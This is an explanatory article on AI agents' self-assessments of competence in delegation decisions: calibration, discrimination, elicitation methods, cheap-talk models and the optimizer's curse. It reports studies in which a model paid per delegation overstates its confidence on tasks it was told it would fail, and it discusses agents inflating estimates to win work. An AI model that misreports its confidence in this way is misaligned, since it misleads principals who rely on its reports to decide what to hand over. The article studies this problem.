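# AI systems as judges of their own competence in decisions to delegate

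## What a principal asks and what a useful answer contains

AI systems now do work that people used to do themselves or give to colleagues, such as repairing software, searching records and answering customers. Delegation means handing a task, or standing authority over a kind of task, to such a system. The principal is the person or organisation that makes this decision and bears the result. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running programs. Before delegating, a principal wants to know whether the agent can do the task, and one easy way to find out is to ask it. The reply is a self-assessment, which is the system's own statement of whether it will succeed or has succeeded, or of how likely that is.

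*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A software engineer has to fix an error in an authentication service, the part of a program that checks who is logging in. Before she hands the job to a coding agent, she asks for the chance of success and gets 72%. She asks again while the agent works and gets 78%, then 92% once the patch (the change to the code) is finished. A last review that looks for problems gives 85%, but the patch fails. Separate agents give these estimates, but in the experiments behind the example they run on the same underlying model as the coding agent, so the model is in effect assessing its own work.

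One failure can't show that the 92% was wrong. If 92% is the right figure, eight patches in every hundred will still fail, and this may have been one of them. Only a record of many tasks can show whether the figure was wrong. Kaddour and colleagues collected such a record and found evidence of overconfidence. One model's reviewers predicted 73% success on average, but only 35% of the patches worked.

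### What "can you do this?" leaves open

The engineer's question could mean several things. Its literal meaning is whether the agent could ever do the task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) ran language models 32 times on each command-line task. On one set of tasks, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 42% of its attempts but solved 85% of the tasks at least once. It could truthfully answer "yes, I can" for most of those tasks, but that answer would be a poor guide to whether its next attempt would succeed.

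The engineer needs to know how often the agent succeeds on a single attempt. The same estimate can be fairly accurate from one model and badly wrong from another. On one task in the same study, Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success before starting. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

She also needs to know how much harm a failure could do, since a broken patch might take ten minutes to fix or destroy a customer database. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes among the characteristics of a task whether its effects can be undone and how hard it is to check the outcome. If the outcome is hard to check, she may not notice a failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who may check the AI's output and redo it if she finds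 an error. In the paper's illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, so she does worse by delegating without checking than by working alone. If she catches four in five of the AI's errors, the success rate rises to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.86, which is better than either achieves alone.

A stated percentage covers only how often the agent is likely to succeed. The decision to delegate also depends on the task and on the engineer's ability to spot a bad patch, about which the agent may know little. People who regularly delegate to AI seem to weigh these things already. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that 55% used Claude daily to debug code, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. In interviews, they described handing over tasks that were easy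 to check or low-stakes. The models in that survey are long out of date, but the reasons for keeping a task back are not specific to them.

### The break-even probability

How high must the chance of success be before delegation pays? Let a success be worth G to the principal, let a failure cost her L, and let V be the value of not delegating, whether that means doing the work herself, paying a colleague or living with the fault. All three have to be in the same units. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating is worth on average

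p × G − (1 − p) × L.

She should delegate when this is more than V. Adding L to both sides gives p × (G + L) > V + L, and therefore

p > (V + L) / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If G = 10, L = 40 and V = 5, the threshold is 45/50, or 0.90, so an agent that fails one time in eight is not good enough. Compared with keeping the task, delegation gains the principal 5 if it works (10 instead of 5) and loses her 45 if it doesn't (−40 instead of 5), so she needs odds of nine to one in favour of success to break even.

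Doctors have long used the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor should treat an uncertain disease when its probability exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With the engineer's numbers, B = 5 and H = 45, the threshold is again 0.90.

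Now suppose the agent's stated probability of success is 0.92. That is above the threshold, and the expected value of delegating appears to be 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 40 = 6.0, which is 1 more than she would get by keeping the task. But if the agent's real success rate on such tasks is 0.75, the expected value is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, which is 7.5 less than she would get by keeping it.

The same overstatement can also be harmless. If the loss from a failure were 1 instead of 40, the threshold would be 6/11, about 0.55, and she would be right to delegate at either 0.75 or 0.92. An error in the estimate changes her decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. Checking can also lower the threshold. Suppose she catches nine in ten failures before they do harm, and the loss from a caught failure is 5 instead of 40. The average loss per failure falls to 8.5 and the break-even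 probability to about 0.73, so the agent with the 0.75 record is now just worth using, ignoring the time she spends checking.

### Calibration and discrimination

The engineer can use the threshold to act on an agent's probabilities if she can trust them, which depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% succeed. It discriminates well if it gives higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

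Three hypothetical systems face the same ten tasks. Each would succeed on the first seven and fail on the last three, and each states its chances of success beforehand.

| Task | Outcome | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | success | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | success | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 | success | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5 | success | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
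| 6 | success | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 7 | success | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 8 | failure | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 9 | failure | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 10 | failure | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

System A always gives its base rate, the share of comparable tasks on which it succeeds. It is perfectly calibrated, because it gives 70% every time and succeeds 70% of the time, but its answers can't help the engineer choose among the ten tasks, since every task gets the same number. With a threshold of 0.90, she keeps all ten and ends up with 50. The estimate is still useful to her, because delegating all ten would have left her with 7 × 10 − 3 × 40 = −50. But she can't learn from it that five of the tasks were safe to delegate.

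System B does separate those five from the rest, but both of its figures are above 0.90, so an engineer who takes them at face value delegates everything and loses 50. She does worse with B than with A, even though B gives her more information. System C sorts the tasks exactly as B does but gives the right figures, so she delegates the first five, keeps the others and gains 75.

B's fault is easier to repair. Given a record, the principal can replace each of B's figures with the success rate that has followed it, which turns B into C. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster can do this as the forecasts come in, using only the results so far, and improve on any badly calibrated forecast without losing the sorting. In practice this takes far more than ten tasks, because five successes out of five do not establish a probability of 1.00. No such correction helps with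 System A, because there is nothing to relabel.

Real agents often look more like B than A. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the confidence scores of the agents it covers are useful for ranking, but need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

### How researchers score the answers

The simplest measure is overconfidence, the average stated probability minus the actual success rate. For System B that is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Overconfidence on some tasks and underconfidence on others can cancel out in this average, so researchers also use the expected calibration error. They group the tasks by stated probability, measure the size of the gap between stated probability and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. System B has gaps of 0.02 in its upper group and 0.52 in its lower one,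 and the groups are equal in size, so its error is 0.27. Systems A and C both have an error of 0.

A does so well because of a known weakness in this family of measures. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on a finite set of cases, always predicting the base rate can even get a lower calibration error than predicting each case's own true probability.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties conventionally counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ten tasks contain 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a success and a failure. System B rates the success higher in 15 pairs and ties in 6, so it scores (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86. System C gets the same score because AUROC depends only on the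 order of the ratings. System A ties on every pair and scores 0.5.

The Brier score combines both properties by averaging the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 0.92 adds 0.0064 to the total if the task succeeds and 0.8464 if it fails, so confident failures dominate the total.

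| | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Engineer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 50 |
| System B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.26 | −50 |
| System C | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 75 |

Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score over calibration as a test of expertise, and they express the score as the sum of two parts. The first is the penalty for wrong labels, which is 0.135 for System B and zero for Systems A and C. The second is the uncertainty left within each group of equally rated tasks, which is 0.21 for A and 0.12 for B and C. Lower scores are better, and a system gets its lowest expected score by reporting its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.70, the expected score is 0.21 when the system reports 0.70 and 0.25 when it reports 0.90.

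A principal who looks at only one of these figures can make serious mistakes, because one can improve without the other. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent ones, but discrimination had not improved on one of the two sets of tasks.

### When the system answers, and whether it reports what it knows

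Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish a model's in-advance estimates of its own success, made before it attempts a task, from its after-the-fact estimates, made once it has produced an answer. The engineer's 72% was an in-advance estimate and bears on whether to hand over the job, while her 92% came after the fact and bears on whether to accept the patch or look at it more closely. Results for one kind of estimate do not necessarily hold for the other.

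Getting a model to estimate its chance of success before it attempts a task takes some care. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model only the task description, asked it to "estimate the probability that you will complete this task successfully", and averaged five replies. For tests with short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues switched off the reasoning of models that reason at length before they reply. Otherwise, such a model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before stating its "advance" confidence.

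Agents also make claims without giving a probability, about their general ability ("I am good at debugging") or about completed work ("I ran the tests and they pass"). Either example is an overclaim if the record contradicts it. An agent underclaims when it states less ability than the record shows.

A false statement may be an honest mistake, where the system's best estimate is wrong, or it may be misleading, where the system has a better estimate than the one it gives. An engineer who sees high reported confidence followed by a failed patch can't tell which happened. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) separates the two by telling a language model its true chance of success on each task, which rules out honest error. The model played an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told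 it would probably fail.

This difference affects how much a principal can gain by correcting the system's numbers. An honest but overconfident system may behave like System B, whose numbers a principal can correct from the record. A system with an incentive to get the work has reason to give the same high number to tasks it is likely to fail as to tasks it is likely to complete. If it does, correcting the numbers yields only the base rate, as with System A. The record may also be incomplete. In the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse, the user sees a task's outcome only if she delegates it, so she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded at the tasks she kept.

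People disagree about how much weight a principal should give to what an AI system says about itself. Some argue that the answer is informative even when it contains errors. Others hold that no adviser, including an AI system, should judge its own case. A less common view is that AI systems also often understate what they can do, so the engineer's experience of overstatement shows only part of the problem.

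## The case for asking the AI about its own competence

Before she hands over the authentication fault, the engineer could look up the agent's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks with known answers. Suppose it solves 70% of them. That figure is an average over other people's bugs, so it would be the same however easy or hard her bug was. The agent can read her error report and her code before it gives an estimate, so the estimate can be specific to her bug. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity she needs as the share of correct results if the model attempted the same task many times, which no benchmark reports for a task it doesn't contain.

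Asking also takes only one more message, and she is free to ignore the reply. Even a biased reply, like System B's, can still help her. If she has ten bugs and time to fix three herself, she only needs to know which three the agent is most likely to get wrong. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident, but that most still ranked tasks better than chance. So asking can be useful even when the agent's number is wrong, as long as it adds something to what the engineer already knows.

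### Four ways to get an estimate

The simplest way to ask an AI about its own competence is to ask for a number. Yang and colleagues used the question "How likely are you to answer the question correctly?", with a scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that this works with any system that takes and returns text. But some models give numbers that are nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or not.

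Another way to get an estimate is to read token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A principal can ask whether the model can do the task, allow only "Yes" or "No", and take the probability of "Yes" as the estimate. This requires an interface that returns these probabilities, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) lists OpenAI's and Claude's among the interfaces that don't.

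Researchers also use the probability a model assigns to the answer itself, but that probability depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The models' stated confidence in the same answers scored 0.70, so which method looks better can depend on the prompt used to measure the token probabilities.

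A principal can also run the model several times and measure agreement. If seven of ten answers match, the estimate is 0.7. Yang and colleagues note that this takes more compute than doing the task, and that extra samples don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. The method also requires a way to tell whether two results agree, which is easy for numbers but harder for code, since two working patches may not share a single line.

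The last method uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of its output. A probe is a small statistical model, often just a weighted sum, that learns to predict success from these activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before the model has written any code, whether the code will pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.66 for a prediction from prompt length alone. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used such probes to choose which of several models should get each mathematics problem. This matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

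Probes are fragile, however. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let one model reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Probes also transfer badly to new kinds of question. Yang and colleagues trained one on obscure factual questions, of which the model got 4% right, and applied it to school mathematics, where the model got 96% right. The probe kept predicting failure, so its Brier score was 0.85, close to the worst possible. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, also found that their probes generalised poorly to mathematics.

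| Method | What it needs | When a principal could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Text access | With any system, before or after the task |
| Token probabilities | An interface that returns them | With open models and some commercial ones |
| Agreement among samples | Several full attempts and a way to compare them | For cheap, repeatable tasks with short answers |
| Probe | Access to activations and a record of past outcomes | When she runs an open model on one steady kind of task |

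Most people who delegate to a commercial agent therefore have only the number the agent states. How good that number is depends on the model. Yang and colleagues measured how well estimates made before answering ranked questions by difficulty, where 0 means no relation to the true order and 1 means a perfect match. On competition mathematics, the numbers stated by gpt-oss-20b scored 0.72, better than a probe's 0.49. Qwen3-8B's stated numbers scored 0.13, while a probe on the same model scored 0.57.

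### The 2022 experiments

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Anthropic. Its results are now out of date. Its largest model had 52 billion parameters and failed most of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K test, while a model with 7 billion parameters gets 93% of them right in experiments by Yang and colleagues. But the study introduced two set-ups that researchers still use.

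P(True) is a model's estimate, made after it answers a question, of the probability that its answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model its own answer as a "proposed answer", asked it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and took the probability it gave to "(A)" as P(True). They tested this on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, word problems and short Python programs. When the prompt included 20 worked examples, the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. Without examples, most of the probabilities were near 50% and calibration was poor.

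P(IK), for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of how likely it is to answer correctly. The researchers collected 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question and calculated the share that were right. They then trained an extra output of the model to predict that share from the question alone. For one question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a relevant Wikipedia article in front of the question, although the training had included no such articles.

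This is quite different from asking a model what it can do. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to state a percentage in words, but dropped the approach after early experiments showed no major gains. P(IK) came from training on thousands of questions with known outcomes, and it worked best on similar questions. After training on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on Python programs, 0.62 on word problems and 0.61 on story completion. On the new tasks, its estimates were often poorly calibrated, mostly because they were too low. Training on every kind of task except word problems raised its AUROC on word problems to 0.75.

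The study also tested whether P(IK) reflects what the particular model can answer or just how hard a question is for any model. It compared two models of equal size but different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) was only about 6 points higher on the questions that it alone got right than on those that only the other did. This weakens the argument that the agent is better placed than other systems to judge its own chances. An estimate of general difficulty would still help the engineer, but she might get much the same estimate from another system that reads the bug report.

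### Ackerman's experiments on choices

Language models learn from human writing that includes descriptions of confidence and doubt, so a model can make a plausible statement about its own confidence that doesn't reflect its internal state. Ackerman (2025) therefore studied models' choices rather than their descriptions of themselves in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge and performance and acting on the results. The design borrows from research on animals, which can't report how sure they are but can skip a trial.

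In the Delegate Game, each of 17 models first took an ordinary test, then saw how a teammate had done on 50 other questions. For each question after that, the model could answer or hand the question to the teammate, and the aim was to get as many right as possible between them. A model that can use a signal of its own confidence should hand over the questions it got wrong in the test. Models might also hand over questions just because they look hard, so Ackerman controlled for subject, length, human difficulty ratings and similar cues.

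Many models showed the effect, but only weakly. The correlation between getting a question right in the test and choosing to answer it in the game never exceeded 0.3. For a model that gets half the questions right and passes on half, a simple correlation of 0.3 would mean that it chooses to answer 65% of the questions it can get right and 35% of those it can't. Ackerman also compared the choices with how widely the model's token probabilities had been spread over the possible answers, which is a more direct sign of uncertainty. That correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

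A model that combines such a signal with a good estimate of its teammate's ability can score higher than either the model or the teammate would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so, with gains of 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four sets of questions. Bias was part of the reason other models did not. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the experiments, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little.

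The Second Chance Game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. Answers can change for no particular reason, so as a control, Ackerman told the model only that its response had been lost. Measured against that control, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

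Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. Compared with the models' choices in the game, these ratings in most cases followed a question's surface features more closely and the models' measured uncertainty less closely. If that holds for agents, the engineer might learn more by giving the agent a real option to hand the bug back than by asking it for a confidence percentage.

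The newest models in these experiments date from August 2025. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so current models may judge their own competence more accurately. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a later set of tests on 20 leading models, found almost no relation between how well a model judged its finished answers and how well it chose beforehand whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline (a correlation of 0.17, very uncertain with so few models). A model that reviews its own patches well may therefore still choose poorly which jobs to turn down.

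### Correcting the numbers from past results

The correction that turned System B into System C can also make weaker estimates useful. Suppose an agent has estimated its chance of success at 90%, 70% and 50%, each for 100 tasks, and has succeeded on 60, 40 and 20 of them respectively. It is overconfident by 30 points at each level. In the milder case from earlier, a success is worth 10, a failure loses 1 and keeping the task is worth 5, so delegating breaks even at a success probability of about 0.55.

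| Stated chance | Success rate on record | Value of delegating | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 5.6 | 5 |
| 70% | 40% | 3.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.2 | 5 |

If she faces another 300 such tasks and uses the agent's numbers uncorrected, she delegates the top two groups and gets 1,400. If she ignores the numbers and uses only the base rate of 40%, she keeps all the tasks and gets 1,500. With the corrected numbers, she delegates only the top group and gets 1,560. She couldn't have identified which tasks to delegate from the record alone. The agent's AUROC in this example is 0.69, about what Kim and Kang measured for stated confidence, so its ranking doesn't have to be excellent to be useful.

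Statisticians have standard tools for this conversion. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to the chance of success, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one small model's calibration error fell from 0.57 to 0.01 after researchers fitted Platt scaling on half of its answers and tested it on the other half.

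The argument requires enough data to measure the AI's bias, and the bias has to be stable, so that "90%" means the same thing on the next task as it did in the record. Suppose the engineer's record mixes equal numbers of bug fixes, where "90%" has meant 80%, and database migrations, where it has meant 40%. If she relies on the pooled figure of 60%, she will delegate migrations she should keep. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) notes that ordinary Platt scaling assumes the same error across a whole task, and proposes separate corrections for clusters of similar cases. But splitting the record leaves less data for each correction. A success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points after 100 tasks and more than 20 points after 20.

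There is some early evidence that a model's bias is stable across tests. Kadavath and colleagues found that training a model to be a helpful assistant badly distorted its token probabilities, but a single adjustment largely corrected them on three different tests. Those were question-answering tests on a 2022 model, so it is unclear whether an agent's bias stays the same when the tasks get longer or the developer replaces the model.

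The estimates also have to be higher, on the whole, for tasks the AI gets right than for tasks it gets wrong. Otherwise, correcting them yields only the base rate, as with System A. Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Qwen3-8B's stated estimates on obscure factual questions, and the calibration error fell from 0.55 to 0.02. But the ranking score rose only from 0.02 to 0.04, and the corrected estimates conveyed little more than the model's 3% accuracy on those questions. When they did the same for gpt-oss-20b on trivia, the calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and the ranking score stayed at 0.67. The engineer needs to know which case her agent resembles when the task is a repair that takes hours rather than a trivia question.

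## The case against letting the AI judge its own competence

There are four objections to relying on an AI's judgment of its own competence. First, an agent may overlook its mistakes because it lacks the skill that would have prevented them. Second, an engineer who delegates based on the agent's estimates of its ability is likely to choose tasks where those estimates happen to be too high. Third, correcting the estimates from past results can fail if the agent responds to the correction. If its training rewards it for getting more work, it has a reason to raise its estimates as the engineer lowers them. Fourth, even if every estimate is accurate, a long series of sensible decisions to delegate can leave people with less control than they would have chosen. These problems have different causes, so solving one may not solve the others.

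### An adviser with a stake in the answer

Courts do not let people judge their own cases, because they may rule in their own favor. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision-maker can still learn from an adviser with a similar stake in the outcome. The adviser knows a fact that she doesn't and can send her any message without penalty, which economists call "cheap talk". *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that cheap talk is the right way to model advice from language models, since they give it after seeing the relevant facts and can't commit to a reporting rule that outsiders could verify.

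The engineer's problem, with some simplification, fits the standard example of cheap talk, which a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through. Let t be the agent's real chance of success on a kind of repair. The agent knows t, while the engineer considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She chooses how much freedom to give the agent, from 0 (she checks every line) to 1 (she checks nothing). Her ideal setting is t, and the agent's is t + b, where b is the agent's bias, which she knows. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual setting and its ideal.

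Suppose an agent has a bias of 0.1 and a true chance of success of 0.50. If the person delegating believed every report, the agent would report 0.60 and get the setting that is best for it. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would report 0.70. The agent can add back any fixed correction she applies, so exact reports can't last.

A cruder message can be truthful. Suppose the agent reports only whether its chance is below or above 0.3. The engineer responds by choosing the middle of the reported range as the setting, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". An agent whose chance is exactly 0.3 does best at a setting of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it gains nothing by preferring either message. An agent with a lower chance does better by saying "below", and one with a higher chance by saying "above", so telling the truth is always best. A cut at 0.5 would not work, because the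 settings would then be 0.25 and 0.75, and an agent with a chance of 0.45, which does best at 0.55, would gain by claiming to be in the upper half.

Three messages are impossible at this bias. Each range has to be 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one below it to remove the temptation to exaggerate at the boundary between them. Three ranges would therefore take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 long. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives a general condition for n messages, 1/n > 2b(n − 1). Two messages satisfy it, since 0.50 is more than 0.20, but three do not, since 0.33 is less than 0.40.

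If an agent with this bias tells the engineer 72% or 92%, she can conclude only that its chance of success is above 30%. That doesn't help her if her break-even probability is 90%. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the agent can't credibly tell her anything. The lecturer compares this to a firm asking job applicants whether they are good employees, since they will all say yes.

The two-message report still reduces the engineer's average loss to 0.031, from the 0.083 she would get by choosing 0.5 every time without advice. She would do better still by letting the agent choose the setting itself, which would always be exactly 0.1 too high, for a loss of 0.01. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal should hand control to a better-informed agent rather than ask its advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large compared with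 her uncertainty. A small conflict of interest is therefore not enough to justify the courts' rule. But the result requires a bias that is known to be small, and a squared loss gives small errors very little weight, so the result offers little reassurance to a principal who worries about a destroyed database.

If b is 0, the agent and the engineer want the same setting, so the agent can report t exactly and she can believe it. Dean's example of fully shared interests is a bomb disposal squad. The objection from interest does not apply to an adviser that shares the principal's aims, though the number it reports may still be wrong for other reasons.

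But the engineer has to know that b is 0, and she may assume it too quickly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) includes a model of people who project their own preferences onto an AI. The loss from delegating grows with the square of the gap between the AI's preferences and the person's, so someone who sees only half the gap expects only a quarter of the true loss. The engineer also can't find out whether b is 0 by watching how often the agent says yes. In the model in *Friend or Foe* (2025), a misaligned AI sends each message as often as an aligned one would, so she would have to compare its messages with what happened afterwards.

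Suspicion also limits what a well-meaning adviser can communicate. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe a result by Morgan and Stocken about a decision-maker who is unsure of her adviser's bias. Even an adviser who shares her aims can then convey exact values only when they are low enough. For the engineer, this suggests that "I will probably fail" deserves more trust than "I will probably succeed", since an agent seeking more work has little reason to predict failure.

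### When the same gap causes the mistake and hides it

An agent with no stake in the answer can still be a poor judge of its own work. Suppose the authentication fault comes from two processes that update the same login record at once, and the agent doesn't understand how such clashes arise. It will probably write a patch that leaves the clash in place. If the engineer then asks it to review the patch, it will probably miss the clash again for the same reason. Kruger and Dunning made this argument about people in 1999.

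Suppose the agent faces 100 bugs. It understands 80 and misunderstands 20, but they all look equally familiar to it, so it gives itself a 95% chance of fixing each one.

| | Bugs | Stated chance | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs it understands | 80 | 95% | 76 | 4 |
| Bugs it misunderstands | 20 | 95% | 2 | 18 |

The agent's 95% estimate is exactly right for the 80 bugs it understands but 85 points too high for the other 20, which account for 18 of its 22 failures. With a record of the agent's past results, the engineer could correct the overall estimate from 95% to 78%, but, as with System A, she couldn't tell which 20 bugs not to delegate.

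Asking the agent to review its own work doesn't help much either. If it catches four in five of its careless slips but none of its misunderstandings, it catches about 3 of the 22 failures. Checking helped much more in the earlier example from Huang and colleagues, but there the checker was equally likely to catch any error. A second copy of the same model would do no better if it has the same gaps.

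One reply is that many tasks are easier to check than to do. People who could never solve a sudoku can still check a finished one. The engineer can try to log in with a right password and a wrong one without knowing how the patch works. Such checks make the agent's blind spot irrelevant, but only if someone else designs them. If the agent wrongly believes that a login should last a day when the specification says an hour, it may write both code and tests that assume a day, and the tests will pass.

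Checks of this kind come after the work, so they can't inform an estimate made beforehand. But people often know what they can't do. Someone who speaks no Hungarian knows that without learning the language. The argument applies to tasks where the agent has a wrong idea of what is needed, and much less to tasks where it plainly has no idea. If the argument is right, agents will judge themselves reasonably well on obviously unfamiliar tasks and badly on tasks that look familiar but aren't. How much this matters to the engineer depends on how many of her bugs look familiar but aren't.

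The reply that tasks are checkable also depends on whether people can still check the work without AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI decisions in government could become too complex for people to review properly, so that any review would rely on AI too. The reply would then hold only to the extent that the AI checking the work differs from the AI doing it.

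### Picking the highest estimate

Even an agent with no stake and no blind spots will make random errors in its estimates. Suppose the engineer has ten bugs and the agent has a 50% chance of fixing each one. Its estimates scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and are too high as often as too low. If she asks about all ten and delegates the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, or about 65%, while the agent's real chance of fixing the bug is still 50%.

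Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculate its size for a choice among three options. Most of the figures they had published a year earlier were too small because of an error in their simulation. The corrected results below give the gaps and overestimates in standard deviations of the noise.

| Gap between the options' true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance that it is really the best |
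|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If the agent's true chances on three bugs were 40%, 50% and 60%, with the same 10-point noise, its true chance on the bug she picked would be 5.4 points below the estimate on average. The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, which is also when her choice matters least. So if she has to delegate one of them anyway, the only harm is that she will be disappointed by the result.

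It does harm when she compares the estimate with the value of doing the work herself. In the mild case from earlier, where a failure is worth -1, delegating breaks even at about a 55% chance of success. Of ten bugs with a true chance of 50%, about three will get an estimate above 55% by luck. Their estimates average 61%, so she expects delegating each one to be worth 5.7. It is really worth 4.5, less than the 5 she would get by fixing the bug herself.

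The standard remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average before comparing them. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler and another paper a year later both approached the problem with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which learns from the whole set of options how far to trust each estimate. In the simplest version, the engineer multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by

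(variance of the true chances) / (variance of the true chances + variance of the noise).

If the true chances on her bugs also have a standard deviation of 10 points, this fraction is one half, and an estimate of 65% becomes 57.5%. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the fraction is 0.8 and the estimate becomes 62%. If the true chances don't vary at all, as in the example with ten bugs, the fraction is 0 and every estimate becomes 50%.

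A calibrated agent has already made this adjustment, so picking its highest estimate does not lead to disappointment on average. The agent in the example is not calibrated, even though its errors average out to zero, because the tasks it rates at 65% succeed only half the time. This is the weakest of the four objections because the curse is a calibration problem, which the engineer can correct from the agent's record, as she could with System B.

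The correction gets harder when some estimates are noisier than others. If the agent's estimates vary more for unfamiliar tasks, those tasks will account for a disproportionate share of the highest estimates. She should then discount those estimates more heavily, but she has the fewest past results for those tasks.

### Many small transfers

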